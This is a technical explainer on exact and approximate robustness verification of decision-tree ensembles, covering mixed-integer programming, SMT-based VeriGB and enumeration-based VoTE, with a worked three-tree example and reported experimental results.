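# Exact and Approximate Robustness Verification of Decision Tree Ensembles

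## What a robustness certificate for a tree ensemble says

A decision tree puts an input through a series of threshold tests, each on a single feature (for example, whether income is at most 30,000), until the input reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction. A tree ensemble adds or averages the leaf values of several trees, sometimes a thousand or more. The two common kinds, random forests and gradient-boosted trees, are standard tools for tabular data, such as loan applications, patient files or network traffic logs, where each record has one column per feature. Robustness verification tries to prove that no small change to such a record changes the model's prediction.

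Tree ensembles need robustness proofs because a low test error does not protect them against attacks. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, trained seven models to tell handwritten 2s from 6s and measured how much each of 100 test images had to change before the prediction flipped. The boosted trees and the random forest misclassified at most 0.25% of the test images, among the lowest error rates in the comparison, but they were also the easiest models to fool under all four distance measures. A spammer who can edit a message until it passes the filter has every reason to look for small changes that flip the prediction.

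### Trees as boxes, ensembles as sums

A random forest trains each tree independently on a random subset of the features and combines their predictions by voting. Gradient boosting builds the trees one after another, and each new tree concentrates on the inputs that the earlier ones get wrong (Urban and Miné, 2021, *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*).

For verification the difference hardly matters. A tree is a step function, constant over patches of the input space with jumps at the thresholds, and an ensemble of K trees is a sum of K step functions:

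$$f(x) = v_1(x) + v_2(x) + \dots + v_K(x)$$

Here v_k(x) is the value of the leaf that x reaches in tree k. The sum f(x) is the score, and with two classes its sign gives the prediction. A majority vote fits the same formula if every leaf holds +1 or −1. Averaging divides the score by K, which does not change its sign. For more than two classes, *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) compares the correct class with one rival class at a time. Pooling the trees of both classes and flipping the signs of one group gives a two-class problem with twice as many trees. The prediction's robustness is determined by the rival class that can be reached with the smallest change to the input.

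A small ensemble will serve as the example from here on. It has two features, x1 and x2, and three trees.

| Tree | Leaf values |
|---|---|
| A | +2 if x1 ≤ 0.4; −2 otherwise |
| B | −3 if x1 ≤ 0.6; +1 otherwise |
| C | −1 if x2 ≤ 0.6; +0.5 if 0.6 < x2 ≤ 0.8; +2 if x2 > 0.8 |

For the input x = (0.5, 0.5), tree A gives −2, tree B gives −3 and tree C gives −1, so the score is −6 and the ensemble predicts the negative class.

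The inputs that reach a given leaf form a box, meaning one interval per feature. The root's box is the whole input space. A test "x_t ≤ η" splits the interval of feature t at η and leaves the others unchanged. The left branch gets the part up to and including η, and the right branch gets the part above it. Repeating this down the tree gives every leaf its box. For example, the box of the middle leaf of tree C contains the inputs with 0.6 < x2 ≤ 0.8 and any value of x1. The boxes of a tree's leaves cover the input space without overlapping, since every input reaches exactly one leaf. In high dimensions, most of a box's intervals are unbounded, since a path of eight tests constrains at most eight features, while images of handwritten digits have 784.

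### Two forms of the question, and bounds from both sides

The perturbation region is the set of changed inputs that a verifier considers. It is usually every input within ε of x in every feature, called the L-infinity ball. For the example, let ε be 0.2. Then x1 and x2 may each take any value from 0.3 to 0.7, independently of each other. Chen and colleagues rescale each feature to run from 0 to 1 before verification, so an ε of 0.1 in their results lets all features change at once, each by up to a tenth of its range. Their method also accepts other box-shaped regions, such as one that lets a single feature take any value and fixes the rest.

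The decision form of the problem fixes ε: is there an input in the region with a different prediction? The optimisation form looks for the smallest ε at which the answer turns to yes. That value is the minimal adversarial distance,

$$r^* = \min_{\delta} \lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \quad \text{such that } x+\delta \text{ gets a different prediction,}$$

where the norm of δ is the largest change in any one feature. Strictly the minimum is often an infimum. In the example, it turns out that x2 has to rise above 0.8 before the prediction can flip. A value of exactly 0.8 is too little and any value beyond it suffices, so r* is 0.3 although no counterexample sits at distance exactly 0.3.

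Anyone who can solve the decision form can find r* by binary search, because a larger region contains every smaller one. Suppose r* for the example lies between 0 and 1. There is a counterexample at ε = 0.5, such as (0.4, 0.9) with score +1, but none at 0.25. There are counterexamples at 0.375 and 0.3125, but none at 0.28125. These five rounds narrow the range for r* to between 0.28125 and 0.3125. Chen and colleagues use ten rounds, which narrow an interval of length 1 to less than 0.001.

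Most practical methods answer only one half of the question. An attack searches for a counterexample. If it finds one at distance 0.4, then r* is at most 0.4, and a better attack might still find a closer one. If it finds nothing, nothing follows: Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, stress that a failed search is no proof of robustness. A verifier works from the other side. When it proves that a region contains no counterexample, r* cannot be smaller than that region's ε. The largest ε that a verifier manages to prove is the certified radius, so for any attack and any correct verifier

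certified radius ≤ r* ≤ distance of the counterexample found.

The distance an attack finds can be much larger than the exact r*. Chen and colleagues compared the two for boosted trees on nine datasets, using an attack that sees only the predicted labels. On a breast-cancer dataset, with a model of only four trees, the attack's counterexamples lay at an average distance of 0.221, and the average r* was 0.210. On webspam, a spam-detection dataset with 254 features, the model had 100 trees. There the attack's average was 0.027 and the average r* was 0.00076, so the attack alone would have made the model look about 35 times as robust as it was.

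A verifier is sound if it never certifies a prediction that some input in the region can change. A certificate is worth having only if the verifier is sound, but a sound verifier can still leave many cases unsettled. Even one that always returned "unknown" would be sound. An exact verifier, which many papers call complete, is sound and also settles every case if it has enough time, either with a proof or with a concrete counterexample. In a binary search, "unknown" counts as a failure to certify, so a verifier that is sound but not exact ends up with a certified radius at or below r*. Urban and Miné point out that some verification tools are sound only for an idealised program that computes with real numbers, whereas the deployed program uses floating-point numbers. This could matter for a tree ensemble when the score is very close to zero, since rounding might then decide the sign.

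A certificate covers one input and one region. It does not show whether the prediction was correct, so papers report verified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and the verifier certifies at a given ε. Chen and colleagues report results for a 200-tree handwritten digit classifier trained to resist perturbations. It classified 98% of the test images correctly, and its verified accuracy at ε = 0.2 was 78%. The other 20% of images were classified correctly but not certified. They may have real counterexamples in the region, or the verifier may have been too weak to certify them, and verified accuracy does not distinguish between the two.

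Robustness under one distance measure does not imply robustness under another. Kantchelian and colleagues retrained their boosted trees on images in which an adversary had altered up to 28 pixels by any amount. The retrained model was the hardest of all their models to fool when distance was the number of altered pixels. But it was markedly easier to fool than before when distance was the largest change to any pixel, which is the measure most certificates use.

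### One tree: the distance to the nearest wrong box

For a single tree, Chen and colleagues compute r* exactly from the boxes, with little computation. For each feature, they find how far x must move to enter the leaf's interval, which is zero if x is already inside and otherwise the distance to the nearer end. The largest of these numbers is the distance from x to the box, because in the L-infinity norm all features can move at once and only the longest move counts. Then r* is the smallest such distance over all leaves with a different label.

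With n nodes and d features, writing out every box takes time proportional to n times d. Traversing the tree once and tracking only the distance so far takes time proportional to n. When the algorithm enters a branch on the other side of a threshold from x, it raises the distance to the gap between x's value for the tested feature and that threshold, if the gap is larger. Otherwise the distance stays the same. The algorithm keeps the smallest distance it finds at any leaf with a different label.

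Applied to each tree in the example separately, this gives 0.1. Tree A turns positive when x1 falls to 0.4, tree B when x1 rises past 0.6, and tree C when x2 rises past 0.6. But the ensemble's prediction doesn't change until the perturbation reaches 0.3, so the robustness of an ensemble cannot be inferred from the robustness of its individual trees.

### Several trees: which leaves go together

To change an ensemble's prediction, an adversary needs a leaf combination, one leaf from each tree, whose values add up to a score of the opposite sign. A combination is feasible if some input reaches all of its leaves. This is easy to check for a given combination, because the leaves' boxes share a point exactly when their intervals overlap in every feature. For a robustness question, the intersection of the boxes must also touch the perturbation region. All inputs in the intersection get the same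 score, so it is enough to check finitely many combinations instead of infinitely many inputs. The prediction is robust exactly when no feasible combination whose intersection touches the region changes the sign.

The difficulty is the number of leaf combinations. Trees A, B and C have two, two and three leaves, which makes twelve combinations. In general, K trees with n leaves each have n^K. One of the models in Chen and colleagues' experiments, for a physics dataset called HIGGS, has 300 trees of depth 8. A tree of that depth can have 256 leaves, so there can be up to 256^300 combinations, a number with more than 700 digits. Many of these are infeasible, but a method that generated them all before checking them would never finish.

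One way around this is to ignore whether a single input can reach the chosen leaves in all the trees. For a negative prediction, the verifier takes the highest value among the leaves that the perturbation region touches in each tree, then adds up these maxima. This sum is the tree-by-tree bound. It is sound because any input in the region reaches one of the touched leaves in each tree, so its score cannot exceed the sum. Computing the bound takes at most one pass through each tree. If the bound is negative, the prediction is safe. For a positive prediction, the verifier uses the lowest values instead.

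In the example, the bound fails at ε = 0.2. The region runs from 0.3 to 0.7 in both features, and within it tree A can reach +2, tree B +1 and tree C +0.5. Adding these separate maxima gives a bound of +3.5. A positive bound doesn't certify the prediction, but it doesn't supply a counterexample either, because there may be no input that attains it. No input attains +3.5 here, since tree A gives +2 only if x1 is at most 0.4, and tree B gives +1 only if x1 is above 0.6.

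Because the example is so small, one can write down the score everywhere.

| | x2 ≤ 0.6 | 0.6 < x2 ≤ 0.8 | x2 > 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 ≤ 0.4 | −2 | −0.5 | +1 |
| 0.4 < x1 ≤ 0.6 | −6 | −4.5 | −3 |
| x1 > 0.6 | −2 | −0.5 | +1 |

The nine cells are the feasible combinations; the other three of the twelve all pair A's +2 with B's +1. With ε = 0.2, the adversary can reach all three rows but only the first two columns. The highest score there is −0.5, for instance at (0.35, 0.65), so the prediction is robust. For a positive score, the adversary must leave the middle row, which takes a change of 0.1 in x1, and enter the last column, which takes a change of just over 0.3 in x2. Only the larger change matters, so r* is 0.3.

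The tree-by-tree bound certifies a much smaller radius. At ε = 0.1 exactly, x1 can fall to 0.4 and tree A can give +2, but tree B still gives −3 and tree C −1. The total is −2, so the bound certifies that radius. Just above 0.1, B can give +1 and C can give +0.5, which raises the total to +3.5. The certified radius is therefore 0.1, a third of the true value. The bound combines two incompatible leaves even in this three-tree example, and it would have far more opportunities to do so with three hundred trees. The verifiers in the following sections differ mainly in how they track which leaves are compatible and how much computing time they use to do so.

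Kantchelian and colleagues proved that deciding whether any input gives an ensemble a positive score is NP-complete, by turning each clause of a formula in the logic problem 3-SAT into a small tree. No method can therefore be fast on every ensemble unless P = NP. This result concerns the worst case and does not imply exponential running time. Even 3-SAT no longer seems to need exponential time, now that OpenAI has published the faster (though still not polynomial) algorithm discussed in the blog Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Vidal and Ferry add that hard problems of this type are often solvable in practice, since better algorithms and hardware have made the leading solvers between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s. Verification over the L-infinity ball is also fast for some restricted ensembles. When every tree has a single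 split, for example, one can treat each feature separately, as *On $\ell_p$-norm Robustness of Ensemble Stumps and Trees* (2020) recalls. The three-tree example is also easy because none of its trees tests both x1 and x2, so one could find the best value of each independently and add the results. This approach does not work for trees trained on real data, which test several features along a path.

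### The exact reference: a mixed-integer program

Kantchelian and colleagues also gave the first exact method that later work measures itself against. They write the search for r* as a mixed-integer linear program, that is, as the task of minimising a linear expression under linear constraints when some of the variables must be whole numbers. Each distinct test in the ensemble gets a variable that is 1 if the test holds and 0 if it does not. The example needs four: p1 for x1 ≤ 0.4, p2 for x1 ≤ 0.6, q1 for x2 ≤ 0.6 and q2 for x2 ≤ 0.8. The constraints p1 ≤ p2 and q1 ≤ q2 keep them consistent, since a number that is at most 0.4 is also at most 0.6. Each leaf gets a variable between 0 and 1; the leaf variables of a tree must add up to 1, and further constraints tie them to the tests on the way to the leaf, so that exactly one leaf per tree is active. A's +2 leaf requires p1 = 1 and B's +1 leaf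 requires p2 = 0, and p1 ≤ p2 now rules out the pair that misled the tree-by-tree bound. One more constraint makes the sum of the active leaf values at least zero, so that the sign flips. Finally there is a variable b for the distance, which must be at least as large as the change in every feature. That change is linear in the test variables: it is 0.1·p1 + 0.1·(1 − p2) for x1 and 0.3 − 0.1·q1 − 0.2·q2 for x2. Minimising b gives 0.3. (For intervals with an open end, where the minimum is only an infimum, the implementation adds a guard value of 0.0001.)

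The size of this program grows only linearly with the size of the ensemble. The difficulty is in solving it, for which Kantchelian and colleagues used Gurobi, a commercial solver. Such solvers work by branch and bound. They drop the whole-number requirement, solve the much easier problem that results, and then split the search on variables that came out fractional. When the solver finishes, it returns r* and an input that attains it up to the guard value. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* therefore treats the program as the strongest possible attack by someone who knows the model; if the solver finds the program infeasible, no adversarial example exists. But the solver may not finish in reasonable time, and on the retrained digit model it was still searching after a day.

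The first step alone, solving the problem without requiring whole numbers, gives a sound lower bound on r*, because its minimum cannot be higher than the true one. Justin, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed-Integer Optimization for Responsible Machine Learning*, call this problem the continuous relaxation. They also warn that how closely the relaxation matches the original often predicts the difficulty of solving a program better than the number of variables does. For tree ensembles the match is poor, because the relaxation lets an input sit partly in one leaf and partly in another. Chen and colleagues found that the resulting bound was far below r*, with an average of 0.064 against a true 0.210 on the breast-cancer data, and 0.016 against 0.057 on a 1,000-tree model for the digits 2 and 6. The relaxation also saved little time. A useful approximate verifier has to get much closer to r*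 while running much faster than the full program, and an exact one has to find the same r* by a better method.

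## VeriGB: the ensemble as a logical formula

*Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (Einziger, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) treats verification as a problem in logic rather than as a minimisation, as the mixed-integer program does. Its tool, VeriGB, combines the trees, the perturbation region and the condition that the prediction changes into one formula. Any input that makes the formula true is a counterexample, and if no input does, the prediction is robust.

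### What an SMT solver does

The simplest logic solvers handle formulas whose variables are either true or false, joined by "and", "or" and "not". Such a solver either finds values that make the formula true or proves that there are none. This is the Boolean satisfiability problem (SAT). Decision trees compare numbers with thresholds, so encoding them requires a more expressive logic. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) extends SAT with "theories", which are sets of rules for reasoning about other kinds of objects. VeriGB uses the theory of linear real arithmetic, in which a formula can also contain linear equations and inequalities over real numbers.

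Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, gives the small example u + v > 10 and u < 0. The solver deduces that v must exceed 10 and returns a solution such as u = −1 and v = 12, so the formula is satisfiable. Adding the condition v < 5 would make it unsatisfiable, and the solver would prove that. Given enough time, the solver always reaches one of these two answers for formulas of this kind, so a verifier built on it is exact.

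Most SMT solvers have two parts. One picks an alternative from each "or", and the other checks whether the chosen equations and inequalities can all hold together. If they can't, the solver records which of them conflict, to avoid choosing that combination again, and tries other alternatives.

### Building the formula

Einziger and colleagues encode each leaf as a conjunction (an "and") of the split conditions on its path and an equation that sets the tree's value to the leaf's value. Each tree is a disjunction (an "or") of its leaves. Since every input reaches exactly one leaf, exactly one of the alternatives is true. The ensemble is the conjunction of all its trees and an equation that defines the score as the sum of the tree values. A classifier with several classes has a separate set of trees and score for each class, and a final condition selects the class with the highest score (the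 argmax).

Robustness is a property of every input in the region, but a solver searches for a single assignment. VeriGB therefore adds the negation of robustness to the formula: x′ is within ε of x in every feature but has a different predicted class. Features that only take whole numbers, such as pixel brightness, remain whole numbers in the formula. For a regression model, the negated property is that the output changes by at least some tolerance δ.

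For the three-tree example with ε = 0.2, let a, b and c be the values of trees A, B and C, and let x1 and x2 now stand for the changed input. With ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", the formula is

$$
\begin{aligned}
&[(x_1 \le 0.4 \wedge a = 2) \vee (x_1 > 0.4 \wedge a = -2)] \\
\wedge\ &[(x_1 \le 0.6 \wedge b = -3) \vee (x_1 > 0.6 \wedge b = 1)] \\
\wedge\ &[(x_2 \le 0.6 \wedge c = -1) \vee (0.6 < x_2 \le 0.8 \wedge c = 0.5) \vee (x_2 > 0.8 \wedge c = 2)] \\
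\wedge\ &s = a + b + c \\
\wedge\ &0.3 \le x_1 \le 0.7 \ \wedge\ 0.3 \le x_2 \le 0.7 \\
\wedge\ &s \ge 0
\end{aligned}
$$

The first three lines encode the trees, the fourth the score, the fifth the region and the last the change of sign. At ε = 0.2, x2 is at most 0.7, so tree C gives c ≤ 0.5, and the sign can change only if a + b is at least −0.5. The possible values of a + b are −5, −1 and 3. Only 3 is large enough, but it requires a = 2 and b = 1, and therefore both x1 ≤ 0.4 and x1 > 0.6. This is impossible, so the formula is unsatisfiable and the prediction is robust. At ε = 0.4, the fifth line allows both features to range from 0.1 to 0.9, and the counterexample (0.4, 0.9) from the binary search satisfies the formula.

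### Two optimisations

VeriGB removes unreachable leaves before the solver starts. As it encodes each tree, it drops every branch whose condition can't be met by any value within ε of x. In the example, it removes the +2 leaf of tree C, which requires x2 > 0.8. This reduces the number of leaf combinations from twelve to eight. At ε = 0.05, each tree would keep a single leaf, leaving the solver nothing to search. The pruned formula is satisfiable exactly when the original is, so the method stays exact. When ε limits the total change across all features, VeriGB can also drop a leaf if reaching it requires changes that add up to more than ε.

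The second optimisation runs one solver thread per rival class, because a single SMT formula is hard to divide among processors. Each thread checks whether its rival can outscore the predicted class somewhere in the region, which involves only those two classes' trees. This takes nine threads for ten digit classes and 42 for 43 traffic-sign classes. If any thread finds a counterexample, the others stop. Proving robustness requires every thread to return "unsatisfiable".

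### What VeriGB could and could not settle

Einziger and colleagues used Z3, a general-purpose SMT solver, and gave it ten minutes per input. They first tested regression models that predict house prices in King County, Washington. For 200 houses per model, they checked whether the predicted price stayed within $100,000 of the original when each of the six features measured in square feet could change by up to 160. No checks timed out on models with fewer than 500 trees, but 16% did on models with 500.

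Handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) were harder. The table gives the results for 200 training images at ε = 1, which lets each pixel go up or down by one grey level out of 256.

| Depth | Trees | Accuracy | Verified | Counterexample | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 87.9% | 16.5% | 83.5% | 0% |
| 3 | 50 | 92.4% | 24% | 76% | 0% |
| 3 | 100 | 94.4% | 39.5% | 60% | 0.5% |
| 8 | 20 | 94.8% | 39.5% | 60.5% | 0% |
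| 8 | 50 | 96.4% | 53.5% | 40.5% | 6% |
| 8 | 100 | 97.0% | 29% | 29.5% | 41.5% |
| 10 | 20 | 95.6% | 39.5% | 60.5% | 0% |
| 10 | 50 | 96.7% | 53% | 38.5% | 8.5% |
| 10 | 100 | 97.3% | 15% | 25% | 60% |

The tree counts are probably per class. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019), which encodes models from the boosting library XGBoost in a similar way, counts a model's trees as the number of classes times the number of trees per class. Counted this way, a "100-tree" digit model has 1,000 trees, and each thread processes 200 of them.

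At depth 8, doubling the number of trees from 50 to 100 raised the timeout rate from 6% to 41.5%. For the most accurate model, the share of robust images could be anywhere from 15% to 75%. The timeouts also weaken the paper's observation that more accurate models of the same depth had fewer counterexamples. The trend is clear at depth 3, where nearly every check finished, but at depth 8 the drop in counterexamples from 40.5% to 29.5% may only reflect searches that ran out of time.

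Larger regions did not always take longer to verify either. For the model with 50 trees of depth 8, VeriGB verified 40% of the images at ε = 3 and 42.5% at ε = 5. An image that is robust at ε = 5 is also robust at ε = 3, so if both tests used the same images, Z3 timed out at ε = 3 on at least five images that it verified at ε = 5.

On traffic signs, only about 1% of the checks timed out, even on large models, and between 78% and 88% of the images were robust. In one counterexample, a model classified an 80 km/h sign as a 30 km/h sign after each colour value changed by at most 3 out of 256.

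Einziger and colleagues also compared digit models with nearly the same accuracy, between 95.6% and 95.8%, but different shapes. At ε = 1, VeriGB verified 53% of the images with 100 trees of depth 4, 39.5% with 20 trees of depth 10, and 27.5% with 18 trees of depth 20. Timeouts can't explain the drop, since they were at most 3% and the deepest models had none. The deeper models also had fewer trees, so these results don't separate the effect of depth from that of tree count. But in the house-price experiment, which varied the two separately, models with shallower trees were again more robust. Adding trees made the house-price models less robust but made the digit models of depth 3 more robust.

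### Long sums, and what a general solver offers in return

Sato, Kuruma and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Verification of Decision-Tree Ensemble Model...*, applied Z3 to the same house-price data, but checked properties over the whole input space instead of a small region around one house. One such property was that every predicted price is below $10 million. They encoded each path through a tree as an implication (if the path's conditions hold, the tree outputs the path's value). When a property failed, they called the solver repeatedly to enlarge a box around the counterexample. An engineer can then use the box as a filter that diverts risky inputs to other software.

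Proving the $10 million property took a single call to Z3, so the call's running time directly shows how verification scales with the number of trees. With trees of depth 3, the call took 0.94 seconds for 100 trees, about 11 minutes for 200 and 20 hours for 320. At 330 trees it exceeded the 24-hour limit. VeriGB handled larger house-price models in ten minutes, probably because a small region lets it discard most leaves in advance.

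Long sums are hard for the solver because a sum that falls short produces a clash involving a value from every tree. Recording that clash excludes far fewer combinations than recording the clash between A's +2 and B's +1, which excludes that pair whatever the other trees do. In a plain encoding, the arithmetic part also has no limit on a tree's value until the solver has picked a leaf for that tree, so the solver may detect only near the end that an early choice made a positive score impossible.

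*Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) prunes the trees and runs Z3 for a limited time. If Z3 doesn't finish, the method splits the input space at the threshold that makes the most leaves unreachable and repeats the procedure on both parts. In the three-tree example at ε = 0.2, one such threshold is x1 = 0.4. Below it, A gives +2 and B can only give −3. Above it, A gives −2 and B gives at most +1. Since C gives at most 0.5, the score cannot exceed −0.5 in either part, so even the tree-by-tree bound proves robustness after one split. If the user stops the procedure early, the results for the parts already settled remain valid.

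Pruning alone removed about 80% of the roughly 5,000 leaves in a 50-tree digit model, and Z3 easily solved what was left. Devos and colleagues tried to turn each of 250 digits into each of the nine others by changing pixels by less than 10 grey levels. Whenever this was impossible, their method proved it. The approximate method of Chen and colleagues could not decide 5.7% of the cases.

A general solver is slow, but it allows any linear condition to be added to the formula. Devos and colleagues let each pixel change by up to 75 levels, limited the total change to 3,000, and required the model to be at least 99% confident in the wrong digit. Z3 answered these questions in 10 to 45 seconds. A formula can also contain two copies of the ensemble. On census data, the researchers searched for two people who differed only in sex but received opposite income predictions. They found such pairs when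 the required confidence in both predictions was as high as 80%, and proved that none existed above 85%. Between those levels, the solver did not finish within 20 minutes.

Kumar used this freedom to test a 100-tree model of earthquake damage against rules from soil mechanics, for example that weak shaking far from a riverbank or similar free face should not lead to a prediction of ground movement. Most checks took under five seconds. Proving that stronger shaking never lowers the predicted risk needed two copies of the model and took 480 seconds. Checking each tree separately proved the same property in 0.6 seconds, which works because a sum of non-decreasing trees is non-decreasing. Kumar also dealt with the rounding problem by converting thresholds and inputs to the 32-bit numbers that XGBoost uses, and ran every counterexample through the real model.

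### Encodings since 2025

Recent work has improved on these encodings mainly by using solvers that handle weighted sums better. *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles* (Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) uses pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are linear inequalities over 0/1 variables. It reports being ten times faster than earlier tools at finding two inputs that differ only in chosen features and get different classes. *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* (Varshney and colleagues, 2026) combines SMT with mixed-integer programming for the same task and, according to Kumar, handles ensembles of up to 800 trees.

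Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles*, use MaxSAT, a form of SAT in which some conditions are compulsory and others are optional and weighted. The solver maximises the total weight of the optional conditions it satisfies, so leaf values can serve as weights and their sum as the objective. They report that their encodings often outperform SMT when computing explanations, and they also give an encoding for checking the robustness of random forests.

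*Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine et al., 2026) is the broadest comparison. It covers the search for the smallest change to an input that produces a desired class, which is the search for r* under other distance measures. A method based on Z3 was the fastest in only one of 3,380 comparisons, although it doesn't support boosted trees and so could not compete on them. MaxSAT did best on forests in which each tree casts one vote, but it needed much larger formulas for real-valued leaves. Constraint programming, which uses variables with finitely many values, was the best method overall. In the three-tree example, a constraint programming solver would give x1 and x2 three values each, one per interval between thresholds. The comparison did not include the L-infinity distance, under which features can change independently and pruning is especially effective, so the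 ranking could differ there.

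## VoTE: enumerating the feasible leaf combinations

VoTE (Verifier of Tree Ensembles) is also exact, but it doesn't use a general-purpose solver. It goes through the trees one at a time and lists every feasible leaf combination with its box. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani first implemented this method in VoRF, a tool for random forests, in *Formal Verification of Random Forests in Safety-Critical Applications* (2019), then extended it to boosted trees under the name VoTE. They wanted a simple algorithm partly because industries such as aviation have to qualify their verification tools, and complex tools are hard to qualify.

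### Walking through the trees

The walk starts with the perturbation region as its box and a running score of zero. At each test in the first tree, VoTE cuts the box at the threshold and follows one branch with the matching piece. If that piece is empty, no input in the region can take that branch, so VoTE abandons the branch. At a leaf, VoTE adds the leaf's value to the running score and enters the next tree with what remains of the box. A box that is still nonempty after the last tree belongs to a feasible leaf combination, and all inputs in the box get the same score.

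VoTE passes each surviving box and its score to a property checker. For robustness, the checker tests whether the predicted class is still the original one. If it is, VoTE returns to the most recent unexplored branch. Otherwise, the walk ends, and any input in the box is a counterexample.

In the three-tree example at ε = 0.2, the region touches two leaves in each tree, which would allow eight combinations. VoTE finds six, in this order:

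| x1 | x2 | A | B | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.4 | above 0.6, to 0.7 | +2 | −3 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.6 | +2 | −3 | −1 | −2 |
| above 0.6, to 0.7 | above 0.6, to 0.7 | −2 | +1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| above 0.6, to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.6 | −2 | +1 | −1 | −2 |
| above 0.4, to 0.6 | above 0.6, to 0.7 | −2 | −3 | +0.5 | −4.5 |
| above 0.4, to 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.6 | −2 | −3 | −1 | −6 |

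All six scores are negative, so the prediction is robust. The two missing combinations both include A's +2 leaf and B's +1 leaf, which no input can reach together. VoTE drops both combinations when it finds the empty piece in tree B, before it reaches tree C. In a large ensemble, one empty piece in an early tree can eliminate a very large number of combinations.

The rows are in this order because VoTE visits the smaller piece first when a test cuts the box in two, whereas VoRF always took the left branch first. A smaller box tends to rule out more leaves in the remaining trees, so VoTE finishes searching it sooner and finds any counterexample inside it early. This order doesn't reduce the work on a robust input, because a proof has to cover every feasible combination.

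The property checker is a separate component, and the tool's code repository, Törnblom's *VoTE (Verifier of Tree Ensembles)*, provides Python bindings for writing new ones. In *Formal Verification of Tree Ensembles against Real-World Composite Geometric Perturbations* (2023), Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani used this to test image classifiers against a rotation, rescaling or shift combined with a change in lighting. They rotated the image in small steps, recorded the lowest and highest value each pixel took, and widened that interval to allow for the lighting. A pixel that takes the values 6, 2, 3, 1 and 4 gets the interval from 1 to 6, and a lighting change of 1 widens it to 0 to 7. Even models trained on images altered in these ways were not robust to the perturbations. However, the intervals let every pixel vary independently, so they also allow images that no rotation produces, and some counterexamples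 may be such images. An angle between two steps could also push a pixel outside its interval.

### A fast bound to try first

Some properties can be checked without enumeration. VoRF can first bound the output by reading every leaf once and taking the largest value in the forest, which no average of leaf values can exceed. In the example, this limits the score to 3 × 2 = 6 over the whole input space. VoTE uses the tighter tree-by-tree bound, which gives 2 + 1 + 2 = 5. Both bounds are sound but incomplete, so each tool falls back on enumeration when its bound doesn't decide the property.

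Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani used VoRF's bound to prove that every probability their forests can output lies between 0 and 1. This took seconds at most, even for forests that VoRF could not enumerate in three days. The property is easy to prove because it holds whenever every leaf value lies between 0 and 1, whereas robustness depends on which combinations of leaves an input can reach.

### Vehicle collisions: six inputs

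The main test of enumeration was a simulated traffic problem. The model predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide, based on their relative distance, the second vehicle's speed and starting direction, and how fast each vehicle is turning. These make six input variables. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani generated 30,000 training examples and 3,000 test examples with a simulator, and set ε to 0.05. That is a twentieth of the range for most inputs and a fortieth for the turning speeds, which run from −1 to 1. VoRF produced these results for random forests:

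| Trees | Time, depth 10 | Verified accuracy, depth 10 | Time, depth 20 | Verified accuracy, depth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 s | 41.0% | 3 s | 28.0% |
| 15 | 11 s | 45.0% | 77 s | 27.5% |
| 20 | 84 s | 48.9% | 930 s | 29.5% |
| 25 | 449 s | 50.3% | 5,499 s | 29.6% |

The times cover the whole test set, so even the slowest forest took less than two seconds per input on average. But at depth 20, increasing the number of trees from 10 to 25 multiplied the time by more than a thousand.

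In their 2020 journal study, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani ran VoTE on the same problem with 20 to 25 trees. Verification took 1 to 511 seconds for boosted trees and 56 to 2,520 seconds for forests.

Deeper trees were more accurate but less robust. With 25 trees, accuracy rose from 90.0% at depth 10 to 94.5% at depth 20, while verified accuracy fell from 50.3% to 29.6%. The researchers suspected that the deep trees had overfitted to clean examples, and in the 2020 study they also trained models on noisy data. This raised the share of inputs that VoTE could certify, but verifying the hardest forest now took 53,387 seconds, almost 15 hours. Part of the reason may be that robust inputs take this method longer to verify, because it stops at the first counterexample but has to visit every feasible combination to prove that none exists.

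### Handwritten digits: 784 inputs

The method depends on trees testing the same features, because their boxes can conflict only on a feature they share. With six inputs, conflicts are common. To count the feasible combinations, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani ran VoRF over the whole input space with a property that is always true. On the collision data, the count still grew exponentially with the number of trees, but each added tree increased it by a smaller factor than the one before.

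On the MNIST digits, which have 784 input pixels, the growth did not slow. Two trees often test entirely different pixels, and then almost every pairing of their leaves is feasible. VoRF finished the enumeration for four trees of depth 10, but the researchers stopped the run for five trees after 72 hours.

A robustness check covers a much smaller region, but letting all 784 pixels change by one grey level was still too much to verify. In the experiments, only the pixels in a 5×5 window could change, and the window moved across the image one pixel at a time. Verifying a forest of 25 trees of depth 20 this way took 17,411 seconds, almost five hours, for the entire test set of about 10,500 images. The forest's verified accuracy was 83.7%. In one counterexample, for a smaller forest, changing a single pixel by one grey level changed the prediction.

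### Bounding first, splitting only where needed

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Formal Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2019), made VoTE much faster by applying the bound throughout the walk instead of only at the start. For the current box, VoTE adds the exact values of the trees it has already processed to the bound for the remaining trees. The property checker now returns "pass" if no score within the resulting bounds changes the prediction, "fail" if every score within them does, and "unsure" otherwise. VoTE stops splitting the box after a "pass" or "fail". After an "unsure", it splits the box along the leaves of the next tree and computes new bounds for the pieces. The method is still exact because once no trees remain, the score is exact and the checker always returns "pass" or "fail".

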